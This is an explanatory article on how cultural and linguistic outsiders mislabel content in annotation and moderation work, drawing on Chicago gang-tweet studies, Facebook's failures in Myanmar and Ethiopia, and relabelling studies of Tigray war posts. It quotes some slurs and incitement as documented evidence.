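# Annotators Judging Content from Cultures and Languages Other Than Their Own

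## What annotators do and how a cultural mismatch can produce a wrong label

Annotators assign labels or preferences to content, usually for pay and under written rules called guidelines. Moderators, a related group, decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. Both regularly judge text from countries, languages or dialects they do not know well. Moderators' decisions determine which posts stay online, and AI developers use the same kinds of judgments as training data, so a misreading can have effects far beyond the original task. An insider to a text shares its language variety and cultural setting, while an outsider does not. The distinction is a matter of degree, and even a lifelong Chicagoan may be an outsider to a post from a neighbourhood a few miles away.

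One tweet from Chicago contained the words "aint kill yo mans" and "ion kno ya homie", roughly "I didn't kill your friend" and "I don't know your friend". A fluent English speaker could understand the words and reasonably conclude that the writer was talking about a real death. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, found the tweet while building a system to detect aggression and grief in posts by young people connected with Chicago gangs. Two local young men, former gang members hired to interpret the posts, identified the words as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Nothing else in the post pointed to a conflict. Frey and colleagues wrote that without this knowledge they would have wrongly coded such tweets as aggression.

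### How judgments become labels

Much of this work goes through intermediaries. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid moderators from outsourcing firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Researchers more often use crowdsourcing sites, where people sign up for small paid tasks. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) recruited most of their 170 annotators on one such site, Prolific, for a hate speech survey that took under ten minutes and paid at least $9.60 an hour.

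An organiser can route each item to annotators who know its language, dialect or setting. Facebook's record during the conflicts in Myanmar and Ethiopia is the best-known example of what happens when routing fails.

Guidelines are meant to make different annotators give the same answer. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this. Vague instructions had forced annotators to rely on their own judgment, so the company wrote detailed definitions, held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Samples of the labels were then checked by auditors, whose answers were treated as correct. A procedure like this makes annotators agree more with the auditors, but whether it also helps them judge what a post meant depends on whether the auditors understood the post.

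Crowdsourcing projects often mix in test questions that the organisers have already answered, and drop annotators who miss too many. Sang and Stanton object that this method presumes a single correct answer. It also presumes that the organisers know it. If the Lil Durk tweet were a test question with "aggression" as its answer, the project would mark down annotators who recognised the song and might drop them.

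Usually several annotators then label each item, and the most common label wins. Ties need a separate rule. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), a study of Amharic tweets with five annotators, resolved two-to-two ties between "hate" and "offensive" as "hate". The finished dataset normally omits the losing votes. When two outsiders and one insider label an item, the outsiders outvote the insider if they both make the same mistake.

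Companies that build chatbots show annotators a prompt and two AI responses, and ask them to pick the better response. The two responses and the choice form a preference pair. Developers use many of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people preferred (usually based on a statistical model called Bradley-Terry). They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score well. If annotators regularly prefer responses that miss a joke, the reward model will tend to score such responses higher. When a moderator wrongly removes a post, its author can see that it has gone and appeal, but nobody can do the same for a misjudged preference pair.

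AI systems now do much of the judging, and a language model that does the work of an annotator or moderator is called an AI judge. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on AI, which it says handles the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and adapts to regional slang and code words. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans in its latest tests. Someone still has to decide what counted as a mistake in those tests, so replacing human moderators with AI does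 not remove the problem of labels from cultural outsiders.

### Where the mismatch occurs

The most obvious gap is language. An annotator who cannot read a post must rely on a translation, and the Indonesian annotators who worked on *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech test sentences for Southeast Asian languages, found that some insults do not translate. They also found differences within Indonesian. People in Jakarta thought the word "dan" ("and") was too formal for a casual post, but people in Surabaya did not.

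Slang and coded terms can mislead annotators in either direction. In the Chicago tweets, "clap" means to shoot, and a clapping-hands emoji can stand for the word. An outsider who reads the emoji as applause will miss a threat. Frey and colleagues describe a user who wrote of being "Jay Smokin", which looks like a remark about marijuana. Jay was a rival gang member whom the user had allegedly killed, and the user named the drug after him to boast and to insult Jay's gang.

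Cultural references are harder to look up because an outsider may not notice them. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) had two social work students and two African American Chicagoans with local knowledge label 1,851 tweets with images from the same project. One local expert recognised a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send home, and so labelled the tweet as expressing loss. Both local experts recognised a set of drawn faces as well-known local rappers who had died by violence. The students lacked this sort of knowledge despite weeks of training, including a week reading the accounts of twenty users.

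Annotators can also misread tone. In sarcasm, a cue reverses the literal meaning, and an annotator who knows every word and reference can still miss it. Social norms also differ, even where the meaning is plain. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), an earlier paper from the project, reports that the students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful, while local experts considered it neutral.

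Finally, a personal stake in the conflict that a post describes may affect an annotator's labels, especially if the annotator is an insider. Patton and colleagues suggest that their local experts may have labelled more tweets as aggressive because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. For the students, a missed threat was a minor inconvenience, and they may have been less inclined to label tweets as aggressive because they didn't want to reinforce a stereotype about young Black people. People with local knowledge tend to have a personal stake as well, which is one reason not to treat an insider's label as correct by definition.

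### Three sources of a differing label

When an outsider and an insider label the same text differently, the outsider may have made a comprehension error, misunderstanding the words, the reference or the tone, as the Lil Durk tweet could cause someone to do. Or the two may have a norm difference, where both understood the text but judged it by different standards, as with the middle finger. More information can correct a comprehension error, but it won't settle a norm difference, because someone has to decide whose standards apply.

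Annotators can also understand a text, share a view of it, and still read the guidelines differently. An example is in the *Knin cartoon* decision (2022) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The case concerned a Croatian video that reworked the Pied Piper story so that the piper leads the rats out of the city of Knin and into a tractor. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, and many ethnic Serbs fled, some of them on tractors. Users reported the video 397 times. In about 40 decisions, human reviewers, all Croatian speakers, found no violation.

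The Board inferred from a pattern of decisions that the reviewers thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats, and the video never names Serbs. What Meta did next supports this inference. Its policy team first concluded that the video broke only the spirit of the rule, because they assumed the wording did not cover implicit references. They decided that it also broke the letter of the rule only when drafting Meta's explanation for the Board. The video had been routed to reviewers who knew its language, but that did not help them apply the rule correctly.

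A label alone does not show which of these sources produced it. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) observes that disagreement in grammatical annotation usually does mean unclear guidelines or an annotator's slip. Its team had to unlearn that assumption when they moved to hate speech, where they found the disagreement meaningful. In HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of all annotator disagreement is between hateful and offensive, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). This looks like annotators setting different thresholds for hate, which would be a difference in norms, but some of those who chose the milder label may not have known how strong a slur was. The counts cannot separate these two explanations, so a study also has to ask annotators what they think the post means.

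### Right by one standard, wrong by another

Calling a label wrong means comparing it with a reference standard. Four standards are common, and the correct label for the Lil Durk tweet depends on which one is used.

The label "aggression" is probably wrong if it is meant to reflect the author's intention, since the writer seems to have been quoting a song. An author label, which the writer supplies, is the surest evidence of intention. In this case the only evidence is the local experts' reading, which is good but second-hand.

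The same label is arguably right under the written policy. Frey and colleagues defined aggression to include "mentioning of physical violence", and a line about killing someone's friend mentions it.

The targeted group's judgment depends on who saw the post. Suppose a young man had died the day before and his friends took the lyric as a taunt. They would judge it aggressive, whatever the writer intended. Members of such groups rarely all agree, though. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the groups they insult, argues that sorting annotators into in-group and out-group misses the variety of views within each community.

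That leaves the view of most people in the neighbourhood. Two experts are too few to establish it, and Frey and colleagues report that their experts' interpretations sometimes conflicted. A larger panel may not give a clear answer either. In the Amharic study, all five annotators were native speakers, but they agreed unanimously on only 39% of some 8,300 tweets.

The right standard may also vary with the category. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) proposes that readers should decide whether a post is offensive, but that a hate speech label should also take into account the person who wrote it.

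### What agreement measures

Because the reference standard is so often in dispute, many projects instead report how often annotators give the same label. Raw percentages make annotators look more consistent than they are when the content they are looking for is rare. If two annotators each flag 5 posts out of 100 and have only one flagged post in common, they agree on that post and on the 91 that neither flagged, or 92% of the total. Two people flagging 5% of posts at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible, which here is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

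The Chicago labels show the same effect in real data. The two students disagreed about aggression on fewer tweets than the two local experts did (5.7% against about 13.4%), but they agreed less once chance agreement is taken into account. The students rarely used the label, applying it to 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets, against 13.4% and 20.3% for the local experts. Patton and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between the students and 0.54 between the local experts, and kappa calculated from their percentages is almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.53.

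| Aggression label | Students | Local experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets flagged, by annotator | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Disagreement within the pair | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| Correlation within the pair | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Kappa, calculated from the shares above | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Local knowledge does not explain all of the gap between the two pairs. The researchers deliberately gave the local experts no definition of aggression, while the students had weeks of training, so the pairs in effect worked under different guidelines. The local experts also worked fast and admitted to some accidental labels.

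Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for mistakes that annotators share. When two outsiders overlook the same hand sign, they agree, and their kappa goes up. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the tweets and were strongly associated with disagreement between students and locals over whether a tweet was aggressive, but they caused no detectable disagreement between the students. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, would probably not have exposed the problem.

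Many review procedures nonetheless treat agreement as a reason not to check an item further. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), experts re-examined only the 1,585 tweets on which crowd workers had disagreed, on the hypothesis that unanimous labels were as reliable as an expert's. Meta had automated a similar rule by the time of the Knin cartoon. Once human reviewers had cleared a post a certain number of times, software rejected further reports of it. This is how Meta rejected the report that eventually reached the Oversight Board.

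## Case records: outsourced moderation in Myanmar and Ethiopia

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a crackdown that drove some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, from their homes. In November 2020 war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. People in both countries relied on Facebook for news, and it filled with posts calling for violence against ethnic groups. Most of the people known to have moderated those posts worked for outsourcing firms abroad.

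The two cases are weaker evidence about misreading than about failed routing, because a harmful post can stay online for many reasons. Tracing a failure to a misreading requires evidence that the post reached a reviewer, that the reviewer made a decision, that the decision was wrong by a stated standard, and that the reviewer had misunderstood the post. For most of the documented failures, the evidence does not show whether the post reached a reviewer or, if it did, whether the reviewer made a decision.

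### Who could read Burmese

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Most people reviewing Burmese posts then spoke English. Many worked in Manila on a project, code-named Honey Badger, that Facebook had outsourced to Accenture. The project hired its first two Burmese speakers in about 2015 and by 2016 had moved to Kuala Lumpur, where Accenture expected to recruit Burmese staff more easily.

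| | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Location | Active users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| Mid-2018 | about 60, plus 3 Facebook staff | Kuala Lumpur and Dublin | 18 million | about 290,000 |

Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond* reports that Facebook had hired 99 native Burmese speakers by the end of 2018. Myanmar has other widely used languages, and a reporter for WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* asked whether any reviewers knew them. A spokeswoman said only that when someone reported a post in a language the company did not cover, it worked with people familiar with that language.

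One former worker told Reuters that when the English speakers in Manila came across possible hate speech in a language they couldn't read, they answered "I don't know the language" and left Facebook to solve the problem. This is better than guessing because it puts no false label on the post, but it only helps if somebody at Facebook can read the post, and in 2014 almost nobody could.

Many posts probably never reached a reviewer. Reviewers worked mostly from user reports, and for years the reporting form was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. Devex reports that Facebook's own systems found only 13% of the hate speech the company acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, rising to 63% by the third quarter of 2018. The software missed posts partly because the way Burmese fonts displayed the script made slurs hard to detect.

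In August 2018 Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some of which had been up for six years. The posts called Muslims dogs and maggots, and urged readers to shoot them. Facebook removed examples that Reuters pointed out and said that all of them violated its policies. Anyone who read Burmese would have understood the examples that Reuters quotes. That they stayed up suggests that too few people could read the posts, or that nobody had reported them. The case is therefore weak evidence about readers who miss a cultural cue.

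In 2015 David Madden, a tech entrepreneur in Yangon, showed Facebook staff a doctored photograph of the politician Aung San Suu Kyi, who is Buddhist, in a Muslim head scarf. He explained that in Myanmar this implied sympathy with Muslims and was a damaging accusation. The picture would have been a better test of cultural knowledge, because an outsider might see only a woman in a scarf. Reuters does not say how any reviewer judged it.

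### Errors with other explanations

In one case, a Facebook post showed a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State, where many Rohingya lived, and called him "a traitor to the nation". An activist reported it, and Facebook replied that the photo did not violate its rules. After six weeks of complaints, a Facebook employee explained that the activist had reported the photo but not the comment above it. Whoever handled the report had apparently judged the photo alone, and a fluent Burmese speaker following the same procedure would probably have reached the same decision. Without this explanation, the rejection would look like a comprehension error. Other rejections may have similar explanations that never came out.

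The most quoted error came from machine translation. A Burmese post from August 2017 told readers to kill every "kalar", a slur for Muslims, that they saw in Myanmar. Facebook's translation feature translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation is not evidence that any moderator was misled. It does suggest what an English-speaking reviewer would have seen if they had relied on the same tool.

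Reviewers also had little time. Former monitors said they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each in an unbroken eight-hour shift. Sometimes they had only a few seconds. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. The monitors also described training that told them to lean towards keeping posts up. A reviewer who left an ambiguous threat online may therefore have recognized the threat but followed the training.

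The formal inquiries dealt with Facebook's conduct as a whole. Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess the company's effects in Myanmar, and BSR kept editorial control of the resulting *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). According to Warofka's *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), the assessment concluded that before 2018 Facebook was not doing enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and the company accepted this. The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar had also examined Facebook's role in the atrocities. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that news outlets had reported BSR's assessment as a confession, which did not match its findings.

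A later UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reviewed 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It found coordinated campaigns to dehumanise the Rohingya, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). A coordinated campaign can overwhelm a small moderation team even if its members read the language well. In a 2022 report on Myanmar, Amnesty International counted the lack of Burmese-speaking moderators as one of several failures. The others included years of ignored warnings and algorithms that spread anti-Rohingya posts, according to Amnesty's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023).

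### The removal of "kalar"

In May 2017, users in Myanmar noticed that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word "kalar", and the apparent ban caused an outcry (The Express Tribune, *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks Myanmar outcry*, 2017). The word traditionally refers to people of Indian origin, but ultranationalists had made it a slur against Muslims, particularly the Rohingya.

The same string of characters appears in harmless Burmese words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists "kalar htaing" (chair), "kalar pae" (split pea), "kalar oat" (camel) and a word for curtain. Facebook deleted a post in which a man asked his friends, with a pun, where he could get his back pain cured. "Ku" means "cure" and "la" marks a question, and together they look like the slur. Other users began to post about sitting on chairs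 and eating split pea curry to see whether Facebook would delete those posts too, and it deleted at least one.

Facebook also removed posts about the word. The writer Aung Kaung Myat received a 24-hour posting ban after warning friends that Facebook had banned the word. Facebook removed another user's post that criticised extreme nationalism.

These two groups of errors probably have different causes. No reader of Burmese would mistake the word for "chair" for a slur, so those posts were removed by someone who could not read them or, more likely, by a filter that matched characters, as users assumed. Either way, it was a comprehension error, because nobody had understood the text. But a moderator who fully understood Aung Kaung Myat's warning could still have removed it if the guidelines required deleting every post that contained the word. In that case, the fault was in the guidelines.

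The removals also failed to stop the slur. Facebook took down jokes about split peas but left up calls for killing that used the same word. The post that became a "rainbow" in translation dates from August 2017, three months after users first complained. Another, from September 2017, described "non-human kalar dogs" and called for the destruction of their race, and Reuters found it still online a year later. Either Facebook had dropped the blanket removal by then or the removal had never covered all posts.

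Fluent reviewers would not have solved every problem, because the category they had to apply came from outside Myanmar. The Burmese term for "hate speech" is a recent translation from English that few people outside civil society groups use, according to Thant Sin Oo (2020), and the speech it covers may not match what people in Myanmar find objectionable. A reviewer and a local reader could agree on what a post meant and still disagree on whether it was hate speech.

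### A test in Myanmar in 2025 and 2026

Human Rights Myanmar, a civil society organisation, tested how Facebook now handles such posts. Between August 2025 and July 2026 it collected 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to justify restriction under international human rights law. More than half of them targeted the Rohingya. It watched each post for a month, reported those that were still up, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

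After the first month, 132 posts were gone, possibly removed by Facebook or by their authors. Of the 100 reports on the remaining posts, Facebook accepted 3, rejected 89 and left 8 unanswered. Appeals led to the removal of another 13, leaving 84 of the original posts (36%) online.

The timing of the 89 rejections suggests a cause other than reviewers misunderstanding the posts. Most rejections of reports came exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most rejections of appeals came after exactly 156 hours. The accepted reports and appeals had no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have closed some reports automatically at a deadline, with no review by a person or by software. It cannot prove this, and batch processing could also explain the timing. It also cannot tell human decisions from automated ones, which matters more now that AI does much of Meta's reviewing.

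Some of the rejections may also have been correct under Facebook's rules, even if they were wrong by the test's standard. Human Rights Myanmar judged the posts by the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework that weighs six factors, including the political context, the speaker's influence and the likelihood of harm. The group expected posts that met this threshold to break Facebook's rules as well. However, about 75% of the posts contained mockery or slurs aimed at an identity, and only 1% incited imminent physical harm, partly because the researchers reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out of the test. In January 2025 Meta had announced that it would focus its automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations.

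### Moderators in Nairobi who knew the words

Facebook's moderation for Ethiopia differed in that the moderators included people who knew the country well. In 2019 Meta contracted Sama, which had never moderated content before, and Sama recruited staff from across Africa. According to Amnesty International, about 25 of them covered Ethiopia, which had 117 million people. They worked in Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, three of the roughly 85 languages spoken in Ethiopia.

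Meta told Amnesty in September 2023 that it could now also review Somali, that it had hired more Ethiopian nationals as moderators, and that it had increased its spending on automated detection in 2021. The four languages are the most widely spoken in the country, so moderators could presumably read a much larger share of posts than 4 in 85. Amnesty does not estimate that share.

Meta's software was also weak in Ethiopia, where the company had no hate speech classifier (a program trained to flag likely violations) in 2020. A year later, an internal document rated the country's risk of violence as "dire" and Meta's capacity to respond there as zero out of three. It is one of several documents on Ethiopia that became public after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of company files.

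Much of the abuse was coded. Tigrayans told Amnesty that during the war "junta" implied that they all supported the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party whose forces were fighting the government. An outsider would probably read the word as political criticism, since it usually means a military government. Similarly, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed had called the party's leaders "daytime hyenas", and other people then applied the phrase to Tigrayans in general.

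Sama's moderators noticed these changes. One of them, whom Amnesty calls Taye to protect his identity, explained how the term "daytime hyenas" spread after the prime minister used it. When moderators spotted a new term, they told quality analysts, who told "market specialists" in Ireland, and a reply could take months. In Taye's account, the moderators were insiders who understood the posts they labelled. The delay arose among the people above them who decided how to handle a term, so hiring better readers in Nairobi would not have fixed it.

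A related complaint came from a woman Amnesty names as Gelila, a worker at an Ethiopian organisation that Meta had chosen as a "trusted partner", with a direct channel for reporting harmful posts. She said that local people know which words will set off violence, whether or not those words count as hate speech under a policy written in an office in the West. Her objection is to the standard Meta applies, so having moderators who understand the words would not resolve it. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that another partner recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

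One of Abiy's own posts shows how hard it is to tell why a post stayed up. In July 2021 he called the Tigrayan rebels "weeds" and a "cancer". Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still online in October 2023. A moderator could have missed that people used "weeds" for Tigrayans in general. A moderator could also have understood the post and decided that it did not break the rules, much as the Croatian reviewers did with the Knin cartoon. The post literally described an armed force, and Facebook's rules, as Reuters summarised them in 2018, protected people attacked for traits such as ethnicity or religion. Meta was also reluctant to judge what politicians say, although it removed another post in which Abiy urged citizens to "bury" Tigrayan forces.

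Time pressure is in dispute, as it was in Myanmar. Former Sama moderators said managers expected them to deal with each item in 50 to 55 seconds. Sama denied this in a reply printed in Amnesty's report, saying it had set no quota and no limit on handling time, and that its goals concerned quality. The rest of the reply discusses working hours, counselling and recruitment, but not how well the moderators covered Ethiopia's languages.

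### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", which had more than 50,000 followers, posted his photograph and accused him of "abuses". Commenters called him a snake. The next day the page named his neighbourhood and claimed that he had helped to massacre people. His son Abrham began reporting the posts to Facebook on 14 October.

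On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home and shot him. Facebook first responded to his son on 11 November, eight days after the killing and four weeks after the first report. Abrham told Amnesty that one of the posts stayed up until December 2022. He also said that, according to neighbours who saw the attack, the killers kept referring to the Facebook post.

Amnesty's account contains no sign that a moderator looked at the posts before the professor died. If nobody did, the failure was a delay in review rather than a wrong label. The meaning of the posts was also fairly plain, since they gave the professor's name, his picture and where he lived, and accused him of mass murder.

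The report also covers Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty employee who researched abuses in Ethiopia and became a target himself. One post called him "the Junta's defender". When he reported posts, he either got no response or learned after a long wait that they did not violate the rules. So Facebook did decide on some of the posts he reported, and a reviewer who did not know what "junta" had come to mean could easily have made those decisions. But Amnesty does not say which posts Facebook cleared, who or what cleared them, or why.

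Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman, was killed in late 2022. Two years earlier, several Facebook pages had accused him of supporting a rebel group. One post mentioned "a feast" of devastation in the making, which takes some interpretation to read as a threat. His family learned of the posts only after his death, and Amnesty mentions no earlier report to Facebook, so moderators may never have reviewed them.

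Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the report's findings and could not comment further because of pending litigation. Amnesty is an interested party because Tekle is suing Meta, though in a personal capacity. Amnesty's accounts of the four individual cases also rely heavily on interviews with the people affected.

### Would better readers have changed the outcome?

None of these failures meets all four conditions for tracing an error to a reviewer's misreading. The "kalar" removals come closest, because Facebook clearly made decisions and some were absurd, but software probably made the worst of them. The rejections of Tekle's reports are plausible examples, but there is too little detail to confirm them. Much stronger evidence shows that, for several years, Facebook sent Burmese posts to people who could not read them, and the company has largely conceded in its own statements that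 it was unprepared.

Amnesty attributes the harm in Ethiopia mainly to how Facebook ranked posts, rather than to its reviewers. From December 2017 Facebook ranked posts by "meaningful social interactions", which gave weight to comments and other reactions, and Amnesty concludes that this spread inflammatory posts to more people. Amplification and slow review make each other worse. Even if a reviewer had correctly judged Abrham Meareg's first report within an hour, the first post would already have been up for five days on a page with 50,000 followers. Removing it then might have saved his father's life, as Abrham believes, but no one can know.

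The cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists and campaigners look for harmful posts that stayed up, and users complain about harmless ones that came down. None of them collect the posts that moderators judged correctly, so the cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate or to compare insiders with outsiders on the same posts. That would require Meta's internal logs, or a study in which people with local knowledge relabel conflict posts, as researchers did in 2025 with posts about the Tigray war.

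### The cases in Kenya's courts

Two disputes over the Nairobi operation were still open in November 2026. One concerns the moderators' own treatment. In March 2023, 184 former moderators sued Sama and Meta over alleged human rights violations and the way their contracts had ended, and that August the parties agreed to mediation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a continuing argument over whether Meta is responsible for the welfare of workers it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, is calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing.

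The other dispute is about the posts. Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, petitioned the High Court on 14 December 2022. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war. They want the court to stop Facebook from recommending such content, make Meta hire more moderators in Nairobi, and order a fund for victims. Amnesty gives the size of the fund as $1.6 billion in one place and $2 billion in another.

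Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is not registered in the country and its terms of service require disputes to be resolved in the United States. Gathimba reports that the High Court rejected this argument because Facebook's content review centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Sama stopped that work three months later. The court also found the questions substantial enough for a specially certified bench. Almost four years after the filing, the parties were still arguing about what the court should consider, and a hearing on 12 November 2026 was to deal with Meta's objections to new evidence.

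## Relabelling studies: local people judge conflict posts again

Researchers can avoid part of the bias in the case records by choosing a set of posts first and then asking people who know the setting to label them under a platform's own rules. Three studies published in 2025 and 2026 did this: one for the Tigray war, one for Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, and one for a single day of Twitter in eight languages. None of them also had outsiders label the same posts under the same guidelines, so their results are better evidence of how far insiders agree with each other and with the platform than of how often outsiders misread a post.

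### Seven experts and 340 posts about Tigray

*The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025) is by researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities. They used keyword searches to collect 5.5 million Twitter posts about the Tigray war, and seven experts labelled 340 of them over four months. The lead author, Ali (2026), describes the experts in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* as activists, journalists and a former content moderator. They had three weeks to learn the guidelines, which were adapted from X's policies on subjects such as hateful conduct, violent speech and harassment, according to Iyer (2025) in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. The experts disagreed 71% of the time at first and 40% of the time after five meetings to discuss disputed posts.

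One post, in Amharic, read "Clean the cockroaches". *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* (allAfrica) explains that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. A reader who does not know this could take the post for a remark about pests. An annotator who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout missed the meaning, while another, who lived abroad and had archived harmful posts during the war, recognised it quickly. The annotator in Tigray was by most definitions the closer insider, but the blackout would have kept that person off the platforms where people used the word. The researchers concluded that even someone with the right language and culture can miss harmful content without enough time on the platforms.

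The word "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, caused a different problem. Eritreans use it for the Tigrayan party, the TPLF, but Tigrayans do not. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party, much as they used "junta". Ali points out that whether the word refers to the party or to Tigrayans in general can decide the label, because a platform may protect an ethnic group but not a political party. The annotators found out that they understood the word differently only when they discussed their disagreement over a post containing it.

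Journalists were better at flagging misinformation, while activists were better at spotting slurs against particular communities. A post with the hashtag "#FakeAxumMassacre", for example, counted as denial of a violent event. To label it correctly, an annotator had to know that survivors and several independent investigations had confirmed the massacre.

Some of the disagreement was about standards and rules rather than missing knowledge. The experts struggled to agree on what counted as dehumanising, and they sometimes objected to the guidelines, which did not cover newly coined insults. Because the 71% includes these disputes as well as misread posts, it can't be used as a rate of comprehension errors.

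### Discussion and majority vote

The researchers also compared the labels the group reached by discussion with those a majority vote would have produced. The two sets of labels differed in 51% of cases. The people, posts and rules were the same, so about half of the labels depended on how the group combined its answers.

This could happen with a post like the one about cockroaches. If only one or two annotators know what the word implies, a vote discards their knowledge, whereas in a discussion they can explain it to the others. Iyer reports that a single annotator sometimes persuaded the rest. But a confident annotator can also persuade a group of something false, and nobody checked the discussed labels against an outside standard, such as a second panel's judgment. The 51% measures how much the procedure matters, while the evidence that discussion gives better labels comes from individual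 examples.

The fall in disagreement raises a similar doubt. People who meet five times learn facts from each other, but they also learn how the others read the guidelines and may get tired of arguing. If a second panel discussed the same posts separately and reached the same labels, conformity within each panel would be a less likely explanation for the agreement.

### What moderators said about hiring and dissent

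For the same study, the researchers interviewed 15 commercial moderators who covered African countries, including Ethiopia. All worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company, which the researchers call OutModeration.

The company hired people mainly for their language skills. It tested their cultural awareness with questions about public figures and political events, but the researchers object that anyone can look up most of the answers online. A test like this probably would not have distinguished the annotator who recognised "cockroaches" from the one who did not, since both could presumably have answered such questions.

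Once hired, the moderators often had to judge posts in languages or dialects they did not know, because the company was short of staff. In interviews for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages with little training data, an industry practitioner said that their company had also given Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they did not understand. Companies try to route posts to moderators who know the language, but the software that identifies a post's language often fails on these languages. A participant who had worked at a social media company recalled that one platform had only two Arabic-speaking moderators for the whole region during the Arab Spring.

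Moderators with good language skills may still be assigned posts they are not well placed to judge. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit, found that Meta required its Kiswahili moderators to also review English posts from outside Africa, which CDT (2024) calls part of a "global approach". The same moderator could therefore be an insider for some posts and an outsider for others.

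Moderators who disagreed with a decision had little chance of changing it. OutModeration settled disputes by majority vote, and according to the study, the larger ethnic or gender group won whether or not it was right. Moderators also faced penalties if their accuracy fell below the standard twice in a row, which discouraged those with local knowledge from objecting. A quality analyst told the researchers that "it's not about what you know" but about what the policy says.

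These accounts come from 15 people at one company, and a platform does need some way to make thousands of moderators apply its rules consistently. But their complaint resembles that of the Sama moderators who waited months for a ruling on new terms. In both cases, the lowest-ranking workers may have understood a post correctly but been unable to act on it.

### Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted

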